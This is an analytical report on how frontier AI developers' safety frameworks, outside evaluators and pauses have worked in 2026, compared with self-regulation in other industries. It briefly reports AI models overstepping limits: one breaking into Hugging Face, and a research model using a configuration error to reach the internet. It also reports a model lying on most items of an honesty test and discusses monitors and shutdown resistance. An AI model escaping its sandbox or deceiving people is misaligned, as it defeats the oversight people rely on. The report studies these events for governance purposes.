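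Evaluators' terms of access may be improving. After a researcher's resignation from Anthropic caused public alarm in September, Dario Amodei promised to give evaluators desks and access badges at the company. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) contrasts this with their earlier access, which was "limited, precarious and often remote". Amodei also promised to let them publish key findings, including what access they did not receive, without Anthropic's editorial control. The November assessment suggests what such a promise allows in practice. METR could state its main conclusions freely and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but readers could not check most of the evidence. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could speed up rival developers, which is a reasonable concern for safety as well as for business.

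### Money, free computing and shared staff

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Its listed supporters include foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds. It does accept "significant free tokens" from developers, meaning free use of their models, and uses them for general research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer withdrew these tokens, METR's costs would rise.

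METR also has an indirect financial tie to Anthropic. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR, gets much of its money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. AISI also funds METR, and the European AI Office pays METR for technical help. This public money makes METR less dependent on industry, but a government that asked AISI for a second opinion on METR's work would be asking one of METR's funders.

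Other evaluators have their own dependencies. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it may have to judge. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that measures models' abilities, received $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. Apollo Research describes a formal conflict-of-interest policy in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) and argues that evaluators should learn from more established industries.

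The 2026 criticism has focused on people. Curi reports that critics singled out individuals at METR and other evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find how to do the most good and treats AI as a leading danger to humanity. Coefficient Giving and some of METR's funders do have roots in that movement. Critics also pointed out that a lead investigator of the Hugging Face breach is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR.

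METR replied that it takes no money from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. The timing is a good answer for that investigation, but his board seat would be a conflict of interest in the next one involving OpenAI. METR's policy is to disclose any conflict it cannot remove, which would clearly include this one. AI companies and safety officials add that the field has always been small and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to testing models. Barnes, METR's founder, has said that METR must compete with developers for staff.

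An evaluator who believes AI could end humanity might exaggerate a danger, while one who hopes to work at a developer might play it down. METR's reviews of Anthropic don't fit either pattern very well, since METR rejected one reassuring argument in May and accepted another in November. These few reports about one company are modest evidence of fairness. Evaluators' fear of losing access is better documented, because METR describes how that fear affected its decisions.

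### Who counts as qualified

Some evaluators have expressed the same fear to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of California's state assembly. She said they told her they must be careful because "we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). In September Governor Newsom signed two bills. SB 813, which AI Frontiers had described as failed, covers independent verification organisations, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether developers should have to let evaluators work inside their offices, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

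A registry would show how few people can do this work on the strongest models. METR's website names 25 technical staff in addition to its leaders. Under the White House Accord, six companies are each due to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. If METR served all six, it could assign about four people to each. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators, but signing it doesn't show that someone can test a frontier model. Large contractors such as Booz Allen also evaluate AI for clients. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many existing evaluations look only at performance and omit basics such as how much a model's answers vary.

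Evaluators also need to run dangerous tests safely, and some have failed to. In July, AISI deliberately left the internet connected. It then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet controls and added live monitoring before resuming most work around early October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). All four of Anthropic's own incidents happened in tests built by one outside partner, and a configuration error had connected those tests to the internet. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and probed its systems in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer can fairly ask for better security before handing over an unreleased model.

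### Which gaps a law could close

More access would let evaluators check most of what they say they could not. A legislature could require developers to provide raw reasoning, monitoring logs, incident records and models without safeguards before release. The EU's AI Office can already demand much of this. A legislature could also forbid silent withdrawal, protect evaluators from losing access over a critical report, and have redacted evidence sent to a public agency bound to secrecy. Someone other than Anthropic and its chosen evaluator could then check whether the evidence supported the conclusion, without revealing the evidence to Anthropic's rivals.

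The law would relieve the shortage of qualified people much more slowly, since training them takes years. If a legislature granted evaluators full access tomorrow, the first constraint might be finding enough people qualified to use it.

Some of the remaining difficulty affects the whole field. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. In the November assessment, METR and Anthropic's researchers saw much of the same private evidence and both remained significantly uncertain about how to interpret it, so leaving the judgement to the developer would not have made it more certain.

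## Whether self-written frameworks constrain their authors

METR could tell Anthropic that its models had plausibly crossed a threshold, but Anthropic can rewrite the threshold. Leading developers have revised their safety frameworks repeatedly since 2023, sometimes just as an earlier commitment was about to become burdensome. Their record can be judged by how strict the frameworks are, how long each version lasts, and whether the companies follow them. A company could do well on one of these and badly on the others, for example by following a framework that requires very little.

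Holden Karnofsky, who developed the idea of these frameworks with METR in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that one goal was to create "forcing functions" that would make companies hurry to build safeguards.

### How the frameworks changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Several of the changes loosened a requirement:

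- **October 2024:** Anthropic stopped fixing its tests in advance and doubled one of the maximum intervals between full assessments, from three months to six. It said the shorter interval had favored frequent tests over thorough ones.
- **March 2025:** It dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below.
- **May 2025:** It removed theft by sophisticated insiders from the attacks that its "ASL-3" security standard had to stop. It explained that few employees could steal a model and that jailbreaks were the likelier route to mass misuse.

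Each reason is plausible, but the timing of the last change is awkward because Anthropic first put ASL-3 into effect the same month. A regulator might have accepted the argument about insiders, but Anthropic did not need outside approval to make the change.

In the main revision of its Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers and said that its usage policies and rules for model behavior would cover the problem. OpenAI (2026) later included a related danger, harmful manipulation, in the Frontier Governance Framework it published for legal purposes, probably because the EU Code requires companies to assess it.

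Google DeepMind revised its framework in February and September 2025. The September version added harmful manipulation, two months after the final EU Code appeared. It also added the danger of a model resisting human attempts to redirect it or shut it down. Whatever prompted these additions, they widened the framework.

### The promise Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The biggest change came in February 2026, when a new version made that commitment depend largely on what other developers do.

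| Subject | Old commitment | New commitment | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards, whatever rivals do | Delay in two situations, both of which depend on rivals | Weaker |
| Future safeguards | Meet the required standard before going further | Publish "ambitious but achievable" goals and grade progress towards them | Weaker |
| Reporting | Report on a model's capabilities and safeguards | Publish an assessment of overall risk every three to six months | Stronger |
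| Outside review | Seek expert input | Get a full public review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and is heavily redacted | Stronger, once it applies |

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its models had approached some thresholds without clearly crossing them, so test results were a weak argument for joint action by the industry. Governments had moved slowly. One company alone might also be unable to build the safeguards for the most capable models. RAND, for instance, had judged that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

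Anthropic could have kept the old promise and defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet. It says it rejected this option because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. I think that counts in its favor, since an open retreat is easier to criticise than a definition that is gradually loosened. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also favors honesty about constraints over commitments that a company would not follow, but raises the concern that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

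Strict rules can also bias how developers interpret the tests that trigger them. In Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" under the old policy, though he doesn't believe this led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But if a developer that admits its model is dangerous must stop while rivals continue, its staff have a strong reason to interpret ambiguous test results as showing that the model is safe. The new policy weakens that incentive, so it could lead to more candid risk reports but do less to stop a dangerous model.

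In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog behind the SB 53 allegations against OpenAI, quotes this prediction. It was largely right about the commitment to pause, though "easily" is too strong for a change that took two and a half years and came with a long public explanation.

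### What happens when a rival has weaker safeguards

All three companies' frameworks now take rivals' conduct into account. Under OpenAI's April 2025 revision, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed. It must also announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 version, the company's adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

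Suppose OpenAI required a filter that stopped 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival then released an equally capable model with a 90% filter. OpenAI could drop its requirement to 95% if it judged that attackers would use the rival's model instead. This might be correct, because the stricter filter would then do little to stop them. But a lower requirement at OpenAI would make it easier for a third company to lower its own, and developers would end up only having to do better than the least careful among them.

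Anthropic's version has three parts:

1. **Anthropic is ahead.** If it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained.
2. **All competitors are careful.** If it has strong evidence that every developer of such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does.
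3. **One competitor finds something better.** If a rival adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

"Highly capable" means able to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically, so a model that is dangerous in other ways would trigger neither of the first two commitments. Even if a model qualified, the other conditions would be hard to meet. Dario Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so clear evidence of a lead would be hard to find. The second commitment would not apply if even one competitor were careless. If five competitors each had an independent 80% chance of being careful, the chance that all five were careful would be only 33%.

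The third part could raise standards. If one of the three developers in the earlier example bought the 99% filter for £2 million, Anthropic's rule would push Anthropic to buy it too. The rule would not help if no developer bought the filter first.

The policy also says Anthropic may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so. That leaves room for good judgement, but the company could decide to continue without breaking its policy.

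### Disputed and missed commitments

xAI is the clearest case of a developer missing its deadline. Under the Seoul commitments, it was due to publish a safety framework by February 2025. It published a draft that Gallagher describes as mostly placeholders, and a fuller version six months later.

The fuller version contained an unusually precise rule that xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company answered that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that a model that acts on its own may pose a greater risk of loss of control. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just inside the limit. It is unclear from the score alone whether this model was more honest or xAI had worked towards that particular test.

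Google's disputes have been about the timing of its safety reports. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. In February 2026 it updated the "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance.

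A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that further tests had confirmed it was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. This is an inference, and Google may have done all the necessary tests before launch, but users could not see the results of any new tests.

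OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a separate safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. Like xAI and Google, OpenAI classified its model as a type the rule did not cover, without disputing the rule itself. No outside body could overrule any of the three companies before release.

Some safety failures do not clearly violate the developer's framework. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) cites OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the company's monitors were not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards throughout development, regardless of release plans, only for models at its highest level, Critical, and OpenAI had not yet placed any model at that level. The company could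 therefore have left the monitors off without violating that rule, so the incident is stronger evidence that the rule was too weak than that the company ignored it.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic has a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher says it is significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy and sets risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says it deals with legal requirements separately to keep the voluntary policy focused on the worst risks. That is a reasonable way to organise documents, but it may make the most detailed promises the hardest to enforce.

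### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The best evidence that a self-written framework can restrain its author comes from August 2026. On the 7th, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that its upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown, and the framework's text supports this.

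OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) put the overhead of the new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored. OpenAI also stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. It attributed these steps partly to the Hugging Face breach and said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework.

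However, OpenAI itself decided when the safeguards were good enough. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and declared the safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. *Path to Astra* reported, among other figures, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the previous model. Refusal was only one layer of protection, so this does not mean that 8.5% of attacks would succeed. But the framework asks for risks to be "sufficiently" minimised, so readers cannot use it to judge whether 91.5% is enough. OpenAI's leaders can also reject the advice of the internal group that oversees the framework.

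The second pause followed a new failure, which the monitors caught this time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The pause halted OpenAI's most valuable work for 11 days.

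It is less clear whether a written rule required the pause. If the research model was Critical, OpenAI could have read the framework as requiring a stop until it had fixed the gap. But the framework set no terms for stopping and restarting training after an incident. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described the company's new training guidelines and said it was still working on a framework to codify them. California's Attorney General was also investigating OpenAI then, which would have made continuing to train much riskier.

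OpenAI says it has since held back other models too, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. These delays suggest that the standards affect its decisions, although outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company would have delayed the models anyway.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and stronger protection for the model's weights. No incident had prompted the decision.

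No written commitment appears to have required Anthropic's delay. The July policy mandates delays in two situations, both of which depend on rivals, and Amodei mentioned neither. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls Anthropic's recent steps voluntary and unilateral, and hopes to formalise them over time. A later chief executive could therefore skip a similar delay without changing the policy. The delay is good evidence that Anthropic will make some sacrifice for safety, but almost no evidence that its framework can force it to.

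Amodei considers a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race, but the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, under the group's model, dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, about 5% to 7% of the delay, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

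If the group's estimate is right, Anthropic may have given up much less of its position than "six weeks" suggests, which makes the delay weaker evidence of sacrifice. One reader of the announcement also asked whether the company might just have moved on to another stage of its normal cycle, which outsiders can't easily check. The delay could still be useful, because six weeks of security work could prevent a theft even if the next model arrives almost on schedule.

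Lifland expects more from another step Anthropic is trying, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to build better ones. If Anthropic kept this up throughout the period of rapid progress, the wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks. Anthropic calls this an experiment, so it can end the wait whenever it likes.

| Step | Reason given | Required by a written framework? |
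|---|---|---|
| OpenAI restricts work on Astra, August | The model might be Critical | Yes, though OpenAI judged when the safeguards were sufficient |
| OpenAI stops some training for two weeks, summer | The Hugging Face breach and the warning about Astra | Partly at most |
| OpenAI pauses training and evaluation, 20 September to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Unclear |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November to January | A higher standard for security and alignment | Apparently not |

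### How outsiders have scored the companies

Scorecards measure two different things. Some ask whether companies did what they promised, and others ask whether the promises were any good.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a rubric to score 16 companies' publicly disclosed behavior against the commitments that companies had made to the White House starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

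A company with excellent but secret security would also have scored zero, so the study measures disclosure as much as compliance. Compliance was hard to measure partly because the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as keeping a vague commitment. Morar and Trivedi (2023) had criticised the commitments in *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* for lacking timelines, auditing and consequences.

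In December 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other safety-critical industries. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

The result depends heavily on the choice of standard, since the top framework was about two-thirds of the way to the best that the industry had written down but only about a third of the way to meeting the outside criteria. Those criteria and their weights are debatable, because practices from aviation or nuclear power may not suit AI. The study also scores documents, so a company could improve its result by writing a better framework and then ignoring it. It predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which would probably lose points for dropping the pause and gain some for its risk reports.

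The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses companies on both their documents and their conduct. In its December 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded eight companies, and Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a C+. The institute campaigns for much tighter control of AI, and the grades rely heavily on the panel's judgement, but the reviewers came from outside the companies they graded.

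### What the record supports

The frameworks have been unstable. Anthropic replaced its central promise before reaching the higher safety levels at which keeping it would have been most burdensome, and OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework 11 days after warning that Astra might be Critical. Frequent revision is sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it makes a framework weak evidence of what a company will do two years later.

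Companies now report more, cover some additional dangers and monitor their own training more closely, but their promises to stop have become more conditional. The weaker promises matter more to the question of who sets the standards, because even if the public can learn from a detailed risk report how dangerous a model is, the company still decides whether that is too dangerous.

Compliance is the hardest to judge, because companies wrote many of the rules loosely and then interpreted them. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra show that a framework can hold back the company that wrote it, but they lasted weeks and ended when OpenAI was satisfied. No frontier developer has yet faced the much harder test of a framework that required it to stop for six months while its rivals released better models.

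## What happened where other industries wrote or paid for their own oversight

Frontier safety frameworks are only about three years old, but chemical makers, nuclear operators and aircraft manufacturers have run parts of their own oversight for decades, and researchers have measured some of the results. Five cases help show how much it matters who writes a standard, who pays the checker, and what happens to a company that falls short. The industries differ in many other ways, so most comparisons are only suggestive. The exception is a trial with pollution auditors in India, which randomly assigned similar plants to two auditing systems.

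### The chemical industry's code without sanctions

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favorable view of the chemical industry, down from 30% ten years earlier. The industry's main US trade association launched a program called Responsible Care in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. The program's six codes contained more than 100 management practices.

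The codes listed areas for companies to work on but set no performance targets. Members had to keep reducing waste, for example, but each chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less office paper. Each company also graded its own progress once a year. The association could expel a persistent offender but had never done so, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

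*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. US law requires factories to report their toxic emissions, which gave the researchers data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 companies owned these facilities, and 130 of those companies belonged to the programme in 1990. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production.

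Members polluted more than comparable non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. The second finding is less certain because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies, although that test relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members might also have appeared to improve more slowly because they reported their emissions more carefully, or have had less room to improve because they had already made the easiest cuts. But the data showed no sign that joining helped. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half, so members could truthfully advertise progress that non-members were also making.

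King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined the programme so that, after an accident, they could cite their membership as evidence that they had followed accepted practice and had not been negligent. A frontier developer could use an industry-written code the same way, and the code would be most useful to the developer with the weakest safeguards.

According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry said it had since changed the programme by replacing the old codes with a new management system and adding a compulsory security programme that outsiders verified. The 2000 study can't show whether those changes worked, but they moved in the direction it recommended.

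### Why nuclear peer review did better

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island damaged one reactor but hurt the reputation of every American nuclear plant. The plants' operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects its own members. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) is the standard account of how INPO transformed safety in the industry.

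INPO hired experienced plant operators as inspectors, so they knew where to look for problems. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes how INPO also gathered the companies' chief executives in a closed session once a year and showed them a ranking of plants from best to worst. Executives whose plants ranked near the bottom had to face the other executives, whose businesses those plants could ruin.

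A year after the accident, American reactors were running at about 60% of capacity. By 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). These figures measure electricity output, so they are indirect evidence about safety, and there was no group of similar plants outside INPO for comparison. But they do reflect the industry's financial incentive to run reactors well, because a well-run reactor breaks down less and earns more. A frontier developer gets no such reward for a filter that delays a release.

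People disagree about why INPO worked. Claims Journal credits the chief executives and the private, highly critical reviews, not federal authority or costly penalties. King and Lenox, summarising Rees, put more weight on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice given the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Both accounts could be right. Embarrassment may have been enough to move most executives most of the time, while the NRC could act against companies that embarrassment didn't move.

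Insurance added to the pressure to join INPO. The nuclear commentator Jack Devanney argues that reactor operators insured one another because they shared liability for a major accident, and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get cover, so membership was voluntary only in theory.

The NRC also accepts some standards that the industry wrote. StoneTurn, a consultancy that reviewed worker safety at nuclear sites in 2011, found that operators set their own maintenance standards and that the NRC had endorsed guidance from an industry group. It judged this "probably acceptable" for power plants because reported injury rates were low. This is a fair example of how a regulator can recognise company-written practice and then check it against results.

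The same review shows that the NRC did not always step in. The NRC's inspector general had concluded that the cost of a shutdown could influence the agency's staff, and this seems to have happened at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In 2002, workers there discovered that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid. Neither INPO's reviews nor the NRC's inspections had found the damage in time.

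James Ellis, a former head of INPO, has listed reasons other industries may struggle to copy it. Nuclear operators had gone through one accident that changed their industry, served different regions, used nearly identical technology and had few secrets to protect. Frontier developers compete for the same customers and guard their methods. They have also had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island, though the Hugging Face breach helped bring six of them to the White House.

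INPO was still active nearly half a century after the Three Mile Island accident, when it helped to prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

### What the aviation regulator failed to see

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a strong regulator may not stay well informed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules for American aircraft and can ground any model, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the checking of designs against those rules. These employees act on the FAA's behalf, but the manufacturer pays them and manages their careers. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of these employees at Boeing.

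By late 2016 the FAA had handed Boeing most of the certification work on the 737 MAX. This included approving the safety assessment for MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at a time from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. In the final design, a wrong reading from a single sensor could set it off. Key FAA officials did not know that MCAS had become more powerful, and the agency agreed to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

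Faulty readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. An international panel of aviation authorities later concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency.

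Lack of information was only part of the failure. After the first 737 MAX crash, FAA analysts estimated that the aircraft could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix. The agency warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

The government wrote the rules Boeing had to meet, but that gave no protection once the regulator lost track of the design. The closest risk in AI is that a developer changes its product after the test. Suppose an evaluator confirms in March that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests, and in April the developer loosens it because customers complain. The certificate would then describe a version no longer in use. A regulator would need to hear about every such change and have staff who could tell which ones mattered.

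### How steel producers packed a standards vote

Private standards bodies often try to prevent bias by opening their membership to everyone. The National Fire Protection Association had more than 31,500 members, including firefighters, insurers, academics and officials. Many state and local governments copied its electrical code into law with little or no change.

In 1980 the association considered approving plastic tubing for electrical wires in buildings, when almost all such tubing was steel. One of its expert panels had approved the proposal, which needed only a simple majority of the members at the annual meeting. Steel interests spent more than $100,000 recruiting 230 people to join the association, attend the meeting and vote no. The largest steel producer, Allied Tube, signed up 155 of them, including the wife of a sales director. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals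 to tell the recruits how to vote.

The proposal lost 394 to 390. If all 230 recruits voted as instructed, it would have won 390 to 164 without them. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel group had got around the association's rules without breaking them.

A plastics manufacturer sued Allied Tube under antitrust law and won a jury award of $3.8 million, which the law triples. Allied Tube argued that it was only trying to influence legislation, which is normally protected, because governments were certain to adopt the code. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defense. It held that the association was not a legislature, even though many legislatures adopted its work, and that some of its decision-makers stood to gain from restricting competition. Following the association's rules did not protect Allied Tube either, because the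 rules were not good enough to stop members with a financial stake from biasing the result.

Allied Tube had a scientific basis for worrying that burning plastic would release toxic fumes, and the jury found that the company acted at least partly on a genuine belief that the product was unsafe. In Yandle's terms, it was both bootlegger and Baptist, and a developer that argued for a strict AI standard could be both too.

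The ruling helps less against a standard that is too weak. The plastics company could prove lost sales, but a person put in danger by a poor filter has no loss to prove until something goes wrong. The damages also covered only the harm that the code did by itself, not the harm from governments adopting it. Developers who persuaded a government to adopt their weak standard might therefore face no antitrust claim over the harm from its adoption, which would matter most.

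The case also shows that the size of a standards body's membership is a poor guide to who makes its decisions. If an AI standards body let anyone who attended a meeting vote, a company could outvote the experts who had studied the proposal by paying for its supporters to travel there.

### The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to measure its air and water pollution on three visits a year. The rules included several protections that people now propose for AI auditors. Audit team members needed technical degrees, and teams had to renew their certificates every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor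 who filed false reports.

These protections failed. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, though a proper one at a typical textile factory cost around 40,000. At that price, some auditors were almost certainly not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave most of them only a token review.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative. Their sample contained 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. They chose 233 at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system ran for two years and had four parts:

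1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

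Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at some plants still under the old system, without warning the auditors, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the actual conditions.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |
| Particle readings that auditors placed just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
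| Particle readings that the colleges found just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings truly within the limit about six months after the last audits | 57% | 60% (difference not significant) |

For airborne particles, auditors under the old system reported that 93% of plants met the limit. The colleges found that 59% exceeded it.

So many results just under the limit could have had an innocent explanation, such as plants cleaning up only as much as the law required, or could have reflected regulatory capture, if officials had set the limit where plants could barely meet it. The colleges' readings ruled out both by showing that the true levels were widely spread. A score just inside an AI developer's own limit, like xAI's on its test of lying, needs the same kind of independent measurement.

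Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm reported more pollution at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had chosen it. I find this the most useful result for AI, where critics of outside evaluators have focused on individuals' friendships and beliefs. In Gujarat, changing who hired the auditors and who checked their work led people who had been filing false reports to report much more honestly.

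More honest audits also led to less pollution. Average pollution at plants in the new system fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the others, a modest but meaningful amount. Nearly all of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers it to 0.11.

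Honest audits gave plants a reason to cut pollution only where the regulator would act on the results. The regulator rarely closed a plant or cut off its electricity for slightly exceeding a limit, but it took or threatened closure, or cut off electricity, in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. Dirtier plants therefore cut their pollution a lot, while plants just over the limit hardly changed, so average pollution fell although the share of readings within the limit barely moved.

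The trial tested the four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. The researchers also tentatively estimated benefits of $7,300 per plant against costs of $1,300, using figures they call far from definitive.

In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, using software that gives neither plants nor officials any say in the matches, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work. The trial's researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network, and its pages describe the adoption but don't measure whether the statewide scheme works as well as the trial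 did. Duflo and colleagues themselves warned that the checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period.

### Which of these conditions hold for frontier AI

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling short has a cost | Missing from Responsible Care; present in Gujarat and behind INPO | Partly |
| Companies suffer for one another's failures | Strong among nuclear operators | Weakly |
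| A capable regulator stands behind the scheme | Helped INPO; failed at Boeing | Not yet |
| Companies do not choose their auditors | Part of the successful package in Gujarat | Mostly not |
| Outsiders can measure the outcome | Emissions in Gujarat and the US chemical industry | For some safeguards only |

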